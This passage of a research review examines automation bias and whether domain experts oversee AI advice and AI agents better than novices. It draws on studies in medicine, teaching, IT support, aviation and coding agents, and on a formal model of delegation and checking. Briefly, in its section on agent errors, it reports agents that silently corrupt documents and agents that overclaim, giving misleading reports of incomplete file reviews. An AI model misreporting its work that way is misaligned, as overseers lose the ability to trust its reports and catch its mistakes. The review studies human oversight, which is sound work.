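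The label made a clear difference among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological literacy highly, but almost none among their counterparts. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou says that the people one might expect to be the most critical users "turned out to be the most likely to defer." The paper's claim is more cautious because some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the groups may not really differ.

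Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let a harsh grade stand mainly because they thought the AI was competent. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the human grader's in both versions. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

#### Physicians

Evidence from medicine, outside simulations, shows that a medical license does not make clinicians immune to accepting software's mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and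 blood thinners. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a leading language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. Neither result includes a comparison with beginners.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without it. All four had tested domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the other nine had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks they didn't care about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and the few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. Counting studies like this is crude, and it can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of motivation, since professionals have more of both. Still, it suggests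 that experts doing familiar work are less prone to automation bias than the most alarming laboratory results imply.

### Years of practice as a predictor

A 2024 study of 140 radiologists in *Nature Medicine* suggests that picking the most experienced people is a poor way to get reliable overseers. According to a summary by the software vendor Evolution AI, years of experience, subspecialty training and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict whether a radiologist would do better or worse with AI, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

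This is compatible with the large differences between residents and specialists in the aneurysm study, whose 140 participants were all already radiologists. If people learn most of what they need in their first few years, there will be a big difference between the first year and the tenth, but there may be none between the tenth and the twentieth. This also fits the Greek teachers, who had taught for an average of almost 20 years. The effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with their teaching experience.

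There are also other reasons why years of experience are a poor measure of how well someone can check an AI's work. Practice improves judgment mainly when people find out which of their judgments were wrong, and in some jobs they rarely do. Someone can also spend two decades in a profession and see few cases of the relevant kind. In the endoscopy study discussed below, the "experts" had practiced for 15 years on average and the "non-experts" for 10, and the two groups assessed similar numbers of relevant patients each year (71 and 60 respectively).

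*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two laboratory experiments in which seeing an aid fail affected people more strongly than seeing it work.

### Experts who reject good advice

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested 372 Danish primary care physicians on written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Before and after seeing a test result, each physician estimated how likely an infection was. Some read that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from a dipstick, the ordinary urine test. The two were equally accurate, but physicians changed their estimates 41 percent less when the result came from the AI.

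About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. Administrative records showed that their clinics used less technology, but that they practiced and prescribed much like their colleagues. This suggests that their reason for ignoring the AI was not that they were better doctors who needed less help.

Physicians who did use the AI made mistakes when combining it with other evidence. They treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they weren't, and counted a redundant second signal as new. In this setting, the errors led to more antibiotic prescriptions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow,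 their agreement is little stronger evidence than one opinion alone. On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

#### Tutors and novices

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared experts (47 trained tutors) with novices (48 online participants without that training). Both groups were taught that good praise acknowledges effort rather than talent, then judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied verdicts, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was wrong on 20 percent of them. The figures below compare judgments made with no AI and with a bare AI verdict. The last three rows apply this report's formula to the published error rates.

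| | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Gain when AI right (G) | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Loss when AI wrong (L) | 14.4 points | 21.9 points |
| Break-even error rate | 24% | 29% |

Novices followed the AI's wrong verdicts more often than the tutors did, but they still benefited from the AI overall because it was right four times as often as it was wrong. The tutors gained almost nothing. Both groups scored below the 80 percent they would have reached by copying the AI every time.

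The tutors' caution lost them 4.4 points on the cases where the AI was right and gained them 7.5 points where it was wrong. With an error rate of 20 percent, they lost 3.5 points overall and gained 1.5. Such caution would help on balance only if the AI were wrong on more than about 37 percent of cases, or if accepting a wrong verdict did at least 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it does in many jobs.

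It's doubtful whether this study is about expertise. Without AI, the tutors did no better than the novices, and their average age was 22. They had training and perhaps confidence, but little skill on which to base their skepticism. The two groups differed significantly in how often they were wrong after the AI's wrong verdicts and after its right ones, but AI did not improve one group's overall accuracy significantly more than the other's.

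#### Endoscopists

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues studied 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which the lining of the esophagus changes and can become cancerous. They report that examiners disregarded correct AI advice in 16 percent of cases, and that experts seemed especially reluctant to trust it. The results are more mixed when their counts are regrouped by what each examiner thought before seeing the AI's advice.

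| Situation | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, examiner wrong at first: corrected the diagnosis | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| AI right, examiner right at first: switched to a wrong diagnosis | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |
| AI wrong, examiner right at first: switched to a wrong diagnosis | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

Experts accepted fewer useful corrections from the AI than non-experts did, but its mistakes misled both groups about equally often. In these counts, accuracy rose from 71 to 74 percent among experts and from 68 to 75 percent among non-experts, so the experts' small lead disappeared.

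The samples are too small to provide strong evidence. The significant difference that Roser and colleagues attribute to experts' aversion depends on 11 decisions in which an examiner abandoned a right answer that the AI supported, and experts made only five of those. Aversion is an odd name for this, since these examiners had given the same answer as the AI before they saw the AI's answer. They may just have changed their minds on a second viewing. There were only four experts, and according to the tables they made 282 of the 1,034 decisions, which is more than four people out of 22 should have made if everyone saw the same number of videos.

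Copying the AI every time would have raised overall accuracy from 74.5 to 85.1 percent, a gain of about 11 points. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have led to correct assessments in about 16 percent more cases, but their figure leaves out the 55 cases in which examiners were right and the AI was wrong. Even the smaller gain is large, and it is evidence that an expert's review doesn't always improve the result.

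#### IT staff and accountability

The clearest study of people at their own jobs is Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*. It analyzed an experiment at a large Indian technology company in which 154 IT support workers resolved help requests, or "tickets," such as a user's request for access to a server. Most workers handled the same four tickets twice, once by hand and once with a tool that suggested fixes from a library of about 7,000. The worker chose a fix and checked its settings, then the tool carried it out. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90 percent of the time.

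Only workers with moderate experience resolved significantly more tickets with the tool than by hand. Those with ten or more years did about equally well either way, and those with up to three years did worse with the tool. Allen and Choudhury's explanation is that experience makes people better at judging a suggestion, quickly at first and then more slowly, but also more reluctant to accept one.

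The most junior and most senior workers lost out mostly by declining to choose any fix, but apparently for different reasons. Junior workers turned down tickets that took their peers about nine minutes longer to solve than the ones the juniors attempted, so difficulty probably put them off. Senior workers turned down tickets that were no harder than the rest. Among attempted tickets, more experienced workers tended to succeed more often, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance in the strictest analysis.

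In interviews, senior staff said the tool showed too little information for them to be sure of a fix, and that they would have to answer for any damage. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," one said. Another worried about a key server going down, and thought an inexperienced colleague would never consider that risk.

Accountability seems to have worked differently for the pilots. Those who felt responsible checked more and made fewer errors, possibly because they had other instruments to check against. The IT staff saw little more than a short label for each fix, so a conscientious person who couldn't verify a fix had to run it on trust or refuse. If that explanation is right, accountability improves oversight only when the overseer has a practical way to check.

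The experiment's design also meant that caution could only look bad. The company's supervisors had made sure, without telling the workers, that the list always included the right fix. Every refusal counted as a failure, and workers got no credit for preventing outages. If a worker can't tell good suggestions from bad ones and the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, running its fix is worthwhile unless a wrong fix does more than nine times as much damage as a right one does good. A wrong change to a server that thousands of people depend on could easily do that much damage, so the senior workers' caution may be sensible there, even though refusing a password reset wastes time.

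Unlike the beginners in the medical studies, who followed advice too readily, the junior workers thought undoing a wrong fix would be more trouble than doing the job by hand. So novices don't always over-rely on the machine. A novice who can't judge a suggestion has to guess whether to accept it, and their guess probably depends on the consequences.

### Skills that fade

Even a well-chosen expert may lose expertise over time. The best measurements of this come from aviation, and they suggest that some skills fade much faster than others. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports on tests of 16 airline pilots. Their hand-eye skills had held up, but the thinking skills they needed to cope without automation had declined, particularly among pilots who relied on it heavily. This is a concern for oversight, which depends much more on thinking than on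 hand-eye skills.

The paper behind that report, *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, notes that aviation rules already treat the two kinds of skill differently. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight (without passengers), but after six months of inactivity they lose the right to fly by instruments, which is more mentally demanding.

In *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight*, Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006) had an instructor rate 110 experienced pilots in a training device with old-fashioned dials. Pilots who used automated modes more were worse at cross-checking their instruments and at flying by hand. This is one of the more relevant results because cross-checking is close to what an overseer does. But it is only a correlation, and pilots who were weaker to begin with may have relied on automation more.

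The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Loss of skill could explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that changes in the patients or the doctors' workload contributed.

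Much of the rest of this literature is argument. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, a 2024 paper, relies largely on earlier automation research and also warns that people may not notice their skills slipping. The August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argues that AI agents push people out of the loop, but it doesn't measure anyone's skills. Losing skill could plausibly make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes, since someone who finds fewer polyps alone will probably also notice fewer of the polyps that an AI misses. But the pilot and colonoscopy studies tested how people performed with less automation or none, not how well they caught a machine's mistakes.

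## What changes when the AI carries out the work instead of giving advice?

Someone who gets advice from an AI still has to decide what to do with it. The radiologists reading mammograms could compare the advice with the images, and the Greek teachers could compare it with the student's answers. An agent instead returns finished work, or has already sent the email or changed the database by the time anyone checks.

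Agents also take many steps, and any of them can go wrong. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each prompt leads to about 10 actions on average, and a typical session has about four prompts, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If each of those 40 actions had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of leaving a mistake behind, about a third of sessions would end with at least one. Agents often fix their own mistakes, but small error rates add up over many steps. Claude also writes about 2,400 words per prompt, so checking a typical session means reading nearly 10,000 words.

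Mistakes can be hard to see in work that looks finished. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), which tests AI assistants on computer tasks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced calendar files that looked valid but ignored people's conflicting appointments. It also gave the wrong reference number for the code contribution that added a feature to the Python programming language. People who know their colleagues' schedules will probably notice a double booking, but even an expert can't tell that a reference number is wrong without looking it up.

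In tests that involved downloading a PDF, the same model overwrote or failed to preserve an existing summary. A person who rejects bad advice loses little, but the old summary may be gone by the time they reject the model's work.

The overseer usually has no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. In several of the medical experiments, participants made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so a disagreement could alert them to a possible mistake. Few people would write a report themselves before asking an agent to write it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues distinguish deciding whether to let an AI act without knowing what it will produce from deciding how to use a suggestion after seeing it. Most advice experiments test only the second decision. People who use agents make both, and expertise could affect each one differently.

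### Silent errors in long documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well AI models preserve a document while editing it. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model makes an edit and then, in a separate session, reverses it. For example, it splits a nonprofit's ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference in content counts as damage.

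Each test ran for 20 edits, or ten round trips. By the end, the three best models at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content.

About 80 percent of the damage came from a few large failures, round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points out of 100. GPT-5.4 had a failure of this size in its first round trip in 14 percent of runs, and in at least one of the ten round trips in 55 percent. A careful person who checked the first two edits would usually find nothing seriously wrong and might reasonably stop checking, but nearly half of the documents that passed this check would later have a serious failure.

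The strongest models' errors were also harder to notice, because these models mostly altered content, while weaker models mostly deleted it. Someone can find missing ledger entries by counting them, but to notice a wrong amount, they have to compare it with the original or know roughly what it should be. Domain expertise should help people notice wrong values. A baker would question 800 grams of butter in a recipe that used to call for 200, and a crystallographer might question a value in a data file that would mean nothing to a non-specialist. DELEGATE-52 can't show how much expertise helps, because nobody supervised the models.

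Reliability depended heavily on the field. Python code degraded by less than 1 percent on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from the same researchers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 98 percent or higher in only 11 of the 52 fields. This makes it risky to compare people who use agents for different kinds of work. Programmers might look like better supervisors than accountants only because their agents make fewer mistakes.

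Microsoft points out that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test and that commercial products can add checks between edits. But GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 when it had basic tools for editing files and running code. Document length mattered more. GPT-5.4 finished at 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and at 60 on documents ten times as long.

These models are all now out of date. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5, so current models probably do considerably better. There don't seem to be any published DELEGATE-52 scores for them, and the evidence from other tests is mixed. In *EditPPT* (2026), a test of 183 slide-editing tasks, Claude Code made unwanted changes at a rate of only 0.88 percent, and a system that restricted the same model to predefined tools lowered the rate to 0.30 percent. But the tasks in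 *EditPPT* were separate, while DELEGATE-52 chains 20 edits together. In November, *WordEval* (2026) reported that many of the eight agents it tested in Microsoft Word still struggled with individual edits, and that even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several.

Asking the agent how the work went isn't a dependable check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed collections of files. Agents read more of the material when told to share the work among subagents, but incomplete reviews were still misleading. Domain expertise may not help much, since even an expert can't tell from a misleading report which files the agent skipped.

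### Twenty professionals and one agent

Ma and colleagues ran one of the few studies that compare experts and novices as supervisors of the same agent. They had 20 employees of a large technology company do the same data-science task with GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, five of each. The researchers classified eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on a survey about their experience and confidence in seven data-science skills. The experts were all five data scientists, two product managers and one software engineer.

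The task came from a real hiring assessment, in which candidates had several days to work without AI. Participants in the study had 30 minutes with the agent to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and to present it in a notebook. A notebook is a document that combines code, results and explanations. The data had no record of who had left. The instructions stated this and made dealing with it part of the task.

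#### Label leakage

A model that predicts departures has to learn from examples of people who left and people who stayed. Without records of who left, someone has to invent a stand-in, such as counting everyone who spends more than 30 hours a week on meetings and email as having left. It is a mistake to then give the model those same hours to predict the stand-in. The model will be right almost every time because it only has to rediscover the rule that produced the answers, but it will have learned nothing about who really leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage, because the answers, or "labels", have leaked into the information the model uses to predict them.

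Before the study, Ma and colleagues found that the agent made this mistake by default when given only the task instructions. The resulting model had a reported accuracy of around 90 percent or more. Only someone who knew that resignations are much harder to predict than that would see the score as a warning sign, and most people would find it reassuring.

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of their notebooks contained label leakage. None of those 11 people noticed.

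| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 12 |
| Notebooks with a trained model | 6 | 9 |
| Of these, notebooks with label leakage | 4 (67%) | 7 (78%) |
| People who recognized the circularity | 2 | 0 |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Working code and full example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

The understanding score comes from five questions about what participants had built, such as which variables their model used. The validity score covers how the notebook dealt with the missing data and whether it avoided leakage. Novices' notebooks were also 14.6 percent more complete on average.

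Experts' finished work was only slightly better. If one of the two experts who recognized the circularity had missed it, the leakage rate among experts would have been 83 percent, higher than among novices. Two novices produced notebooks without leakage, apparently by luck, since no novice recognized the circularity. Even the clearest difference, that two experts and no novices recognized it, could easily be chance, because both people would be experts one time in seven even if expertise made no difference.

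The difference in understanding is larger but also uncertain. Experts had some of the highest scores in the study, but three of the eight scored zero. Because the scores varied so widely, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the experts' lead runs from −9 to 67 points.

#### How people supervised the agent

The experts' scores varied partly because they supervised in different ways. Four experts, including the two who recognized the circularity, steered the agent step by step and challenged its work. Another expert gave the whole task to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said, explaining that he usually worked this way.

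Novices who did try to check their work had little success. One designer who distrusted AI said she could not "really pick out issues" but would keep reading, and her notebook scored 38 percent for validity. Another designer sent only two prompts. He gave the task instructions in the first and asked in the second whether the prototype met all the requirements. He ended up with a complete notebook but scored zero for understanding. A novice software engineer had agents critique each other. Neither her check nor the second designer's caught the label leakage.

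The researchers' own AI grader had the same weakness. An OpenAI model suggested scores, and two human graders checked them. They corrected 15 of the 160 scores, mostly on the item about leakage, which the model had sometimes overlooked. A second AI may therefore be a poor substitute for an expert in catching this kind of error, at least if nobody tells it what to look for.

Careful supervision took time. The notebooks of the seven people who understood their work best were 30 percent complete on average, compared with 76 percent for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score. With several days, as in the original assessment, the experts might have finished their notebooks and caught more errors. The novices might have used the time to learn, but they probably would not have learned enough. One designer spent the session asking the agent sensible questions about concepts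 and afterwards couldn't recall the details.

Novices also tended to overestimate their involvement. Before the session, participants rated how much they usually lead the work when they use an agent. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. Among experts, three were less involved and five were more involved. Some of the novices' gap may be because the task was unlike their normal work. Still, a company that asks its staff how closely they supervise their agents could get inflated answers, especially from those who supervise least.

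Trusting the AI made people more confident in what they had produced, though their notebooks were no more valid or complete.

In a second exercise, without AI, participants looked for flaws in a plan and a notebook. About 70 percent objected to a decision to leave out employees who didn't use the software under study. But nobody noticed that the notebook described correlations of practically zero as meaningful, so expertise made no difference to whether participants caught that error.

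#### Harm in this study

A complete notebook with an accuracy of over 90 percent might persuade a manager to invest in a useless product, while an unfinished one is unlikely to mislead anyone. Of all participants, including those who never trained a model, seven of 12 novices (58 percent) and four of eight experts (50 percent) unknowingly finished with a leaking model. That difference is small for such a small sample, and the counts don't measure how persuasive the notebooks would have been. The novices' notebooks were more complete, so they may have been more convincing.

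Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses. The participants came from one company, did one task with one agent, and rated their own expertise, so the ratings mix skill with confidence. Because nobody did the main task without the agent, the study can't show whether the agent made anyone's work worse. Without the agent, many of the designers would probably have had no model at all.

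### 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code is much larger, covering about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. It looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The ratings are specific to the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert on an accounting script.

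Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the request, or explicit confirmation from the user. A session was "in trouble" if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
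|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success, sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group of user. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. If that is also true of catching errors, a company may not need its top specialists to supervise agents, though it would want to avoid complete beginners.

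Anthropic's measures show how often people got what they wanted from Claude. They are less informative about harm.

The same model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, using some of the same evidence for both. If a user asks Claude to run tests, the request can raise the user's expertise rating, and passing tests can turn a success into a verified one. This is a milder form of the leakage in Ma's study, where the model's inputs had helped to define its answers. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatically recorded data and against a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions, but these checks don't remove the overlap.

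Occupation gives a less circular comparison, because Claude inferred it mostly from vocabulary, files and project context. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30 percent of sessions, and everyone else in about 26 percent. This suggests that a coding background matters little, but expertise could still matter, since a lawyer automating a legal task may know more about it than an engineer.

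Abandonment is also a poor measure of harm. Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if Claude judged it a failure and no code had been written. Someone who gives up at that point has wasted some time but usually hasn't broken anything, although 17 percent of all sessions involved operating software, where an agent could damage a live system without writing any code. Failures that left code behind are more worrying, though people at least know that those sessions went badly. The published rates imply that such failures made up about 21 percent of troubled sessions for novices and roughly 12 to 15 percent for intermediate and more expert users, a much smaller gap than the threefold one in abandonment.

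The most dangerous sessions are probably counted as successes, because when neither the agent nor the user notices a mistake, the transcript may look exactly like that of a good session. The Tastemaker writer confirmed that her connector worked, so her session could easily have counted as a verified success while the app was open to strangers. If novices are more likely to confirm such false successes, Anthropic's figures understate the advantage of expertise. But novices may also save their work or run tests less often, which would leave some of their real successes unverified and make the figures overstate that advantage. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

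Experts also gave Claude more to do at a time. Each prompt led to about 12 actions in a typical expert session and five in a typical novice session, a factor of 2.4. Much of this gap seems to reflect differences in the work or the model. With those held constant, actions per prompt rose by 9 percent per level of expertise, or about 41 percent from novice to expert. Letting the agent do more between instructions may be sensible if experts' instructions are more precise, but it also gives a mistake more time to spread.

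### Experience with the tool

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Another Anthropic analysis of Claude Code, published in February 2026, compared users by how much they had used it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 percent among people with roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, users went from interrupting Claude in about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

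The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves actions one at a time can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who approves everything in advance has to interrupt the agent as it runs. Experienced users may have learned which steps are worth watching. Or, like pilots who have spent years with reliable automation, they may have lost the habit of checking and now interrupt only when something goes visibly wrong. The analysis doesn't show which explanation is right, because it didn't measure whether the interruptions were justified or how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

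Some of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that people may be adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who disliked the product may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

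All of this concerns experience with the tool, so we can infer little from it about domain expertise. If a designer who can't read code approves actions automatically as often as an experienced engineer does, she gives up as many chances to stop a mistake before it happens and is less likely to recognize one later.

### Delegating an investment portfolio

In *Experts, Novices, and AI*, Zhao and Gao (2025) come closer to measuring losses, with an experiment in which people managed an investment portfolio and could delegate to an AI. When the environment was fairly predictable, novices benefited more from delegating than experts did. When it was uncertain, novices could lose more, and experts did better.

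Zhao's dissertation, *Role of Human Expertise in Influencing Human-AI Delegation and Task Performance*, appears to describe the same experiment. The experiment had 162 participants, and novices were more likely than experts to delegate to the AI. Delegating more helped the novices in predictable conditions but hurt them in uncertain ones, because an AI can lose some of its advantages when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

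The experts seem to have been cautious in general, like the tutors who rejected good and bad advice alike, and their caution happened to suit the uncertain condition. If they could tell when the AI would fail, they should have delegated freely when conditions were predictable, but their reluctance held them back. The results are therefore better evidence of willingness to delegate than of checking ability.

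They do show that changing only the AI's reliability can reverse which group loses more. Even if both groups were equally bad at spotting errors, the people who delegate more would tend to do better in an experiment with a very good agent and worse in one with a poor agent.

### Which parts of harm the studies cover

Of the four factors that make up expected harm (delegation, agent errors, missed errors and severity), each study covers only some.

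| Study | What it informs | Compares domain experts with novices? |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | How often the agent errs, and how much content it damages | No |
| Ma and colleagues | How much people delegate, whether the agent's error remains in the work, and whether they notice it | Yes, by self-rating |
| Anthropic's analysis of expertise | Visible failures, and how much the agent does per prompt | Yes, as rated by Claude |
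| Anthropic's autonomy study, as reported by The Decoder | How closely people watch the agent | No, it compares tool experience |
| Zhao and Gao | Willingness to delegate, and its effect on performance | Yes |

None of these studies directly measures the harm that agents' mistakes cause to novices and experts. Zhao and Gao measured losses, but in an experimental portfolio, and their results don't separate the AI's errors from people's failure to catch them. Ma and colleagues recorded whether people noticed one specific error, but nobody used the notebooks afterwards, so the error had no consequences.

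The largest gap in the research is how severe the mistakes are. DELEGATE-52 measures how much of a document a model damages, but it can count a wrong digit in a payment about the same as one in a footnote. No study compared the kinds of systems that experts and novices let their agents change, although the added harm from an expert's wider permissions could outweigh the benefit of better checking.

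## Why might a weak checker hand over more work than a strong one?

Approving an agent's work takes a click, while checking it properly can take an hour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when a missed defect seems unlikely to matter, a shallow review of code is "the rational response even for someone who intends to be careful." *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies a similar idea in a mathematical model of a worker who can delegate to an AI.

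In the model, a weak checker hands over the same amount of work as an otherwise identical strong checker, or less, but checks less of it or none. People hand over more when they are slow at the work themselves. Novices are often both slow and bad at checking, so under the model we would expect them to delegate more and check less. This fits the heavier delegation among novices in Ma's study.

### How the model works

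The worker has one task and chooses the probability of delegating it to the AI (*d*) and how much effort to spend checking the result (*s*), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers differ in checking ability (α) and in working efficiency (β), which is how easily they can do the task by hand.

If the worker alone succeeds with probability p_w and the AI alone with probability p_a, the overall chance of success is:

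p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The first term covers tasks the worker does by hand, and the second covers tasks the AI gets right. The third covers tasks where the AI makes an error but the worker catches it, with probability φ(s), and redoes the task correctly. In the paper's main example, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), so a better checker (higher α) catches more errors with the same effort (s).

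Doing the task by hand costs C_w = 5(1 − β). Checking costs *s*, and redoing a task after catching an error costs C_w again. The AI's own work is free, so the expected cost is:

cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[s + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

The worker and the employer value the outcome differently:

worker's payoff = 8p − 6(1 − p) − cost

employer's payoff = 14p − 12(1 − p) − 0.3 × cost

Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. The worker bears the full cost of effort, and the employer bears 30 percent of it, for example through pay. The worker chooses *d* and *s* to maximize their own payoff. Huang and colleagues picked these numbers to make the model's effects visible, so the results below illustrate a mechanism but don't estimate its size in any real workplace.

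### Two workers with the same AI

Suppose two workers each succeed 75 percent of the time alone, and the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. Both workers have a working efficiency of 0.5, so doing the task by hand takes each of them 2.5 units. They differ only in checking ability.

| | Either worker, without AI | Weak checker (α = 0.1), with AI | Strong checker (α = 2), with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
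| Best choice | Do the task | Delegate unchecked | Delegate and check |
| Checking effort | None | 0 | 0.59 |
| AI errors caught | None | 0% | 70% |
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% | 83% |
| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Employer's payoff | 6.75 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

The weak checker knows exactly how unreliable the AI is, and still does better by accepting its work. Delegating makes failure more likely but saves 2.5 units of effort. Checking isn't worthwhile, because the first bit of it yields only 0.56 units of benefit per unit of effort. The employer cares more about success and gains less from the worker's saved effort, so the employer would be better off if this worker had no AI.

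The strong checker here is stronger than any in the paper's charts, which stop at an α of 1. A worker with an α of 1 would catch 58 percent of errors and succeed 80 percent of the time, and the employer would get 8.5.

With these numbers, checking becomes worthwhile to the worker when α is above about 0.18, but the employer doesn't gain from the AI until α reaches about 0.37. Workers between these values can check and still leave the employer worse off, so an employer who only asked whether people were checking would miss them.

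### Why small differences can change everything

Unchecked delegation saves the worker C_w and lowers the chance of success by p_w − p_a. Since success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker, delegating pays when:

p_a > p_w − C_w/14

For the two workers above, this means any AI that is right more than 57 percent of the time. The employer gains from unchecked delegation only if the AI is right more than 72 percent of the time. An AI that is right 65 percent of the time is good enough for the worker but not for the employer.

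The worker's payoff changes in a straight line with *d*, so if delegating is worthwhile at all, the worker should do it every time. A small difference in efficiency can therefore switch a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. Take two workers who can't check at all and have efficiencies of 0.73 and 0.71. The first gets a payoff of 3.15 by hand and 3.10 by delegating, so they do everything themselves. The second gets 3.05 by hand and 3.10 by delegating, so they delegate everything. As a result, the second succeeds 65 percent of the time instead of 75, and the employer's payoff is 4.9 instead of 7.1.

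A small improvement in checking skill can also make a worker switch from doing the task by hand to delegating all of it. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 switches when their checking skill, α, passes about 0.35. Just above that point, they put a lot of effort (about 0.75) into checking, but their success rate drops slightly, to 74 percent, and the employer is a little worse off until α reaches about 0.39.

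Huang and colleagues describe sharp transitions between working alone, delegating unchecked and delegating with checks. But in their main example, only the switch from working alone to delegating is abrupt. Someone who already delegates starts by checking a tiny amount and checks more as their ability improves. Even the switch to delegating becomes gradual if relying heavily on the AI carries a small extra penalty. Real jobs also mix easy and hard tasks, so people's overall habits probably change less abruptly than the model suggests.

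In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2026), Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues derived the same rule for when a rational person defers to a less accurate AI, and tested whether changing the payoffs changes behavior. They asked 180 people to classify distorted images, either by accepting the AI's label or by choosing their own. With ordinary pay for correct answers, people accepted the AI's label 51 percent of the time. This fell to 13 percent when they earned a flat bonus for classifying images correctly themselves, and to 20 percent when they earned a bonus only where the AI was unsure.

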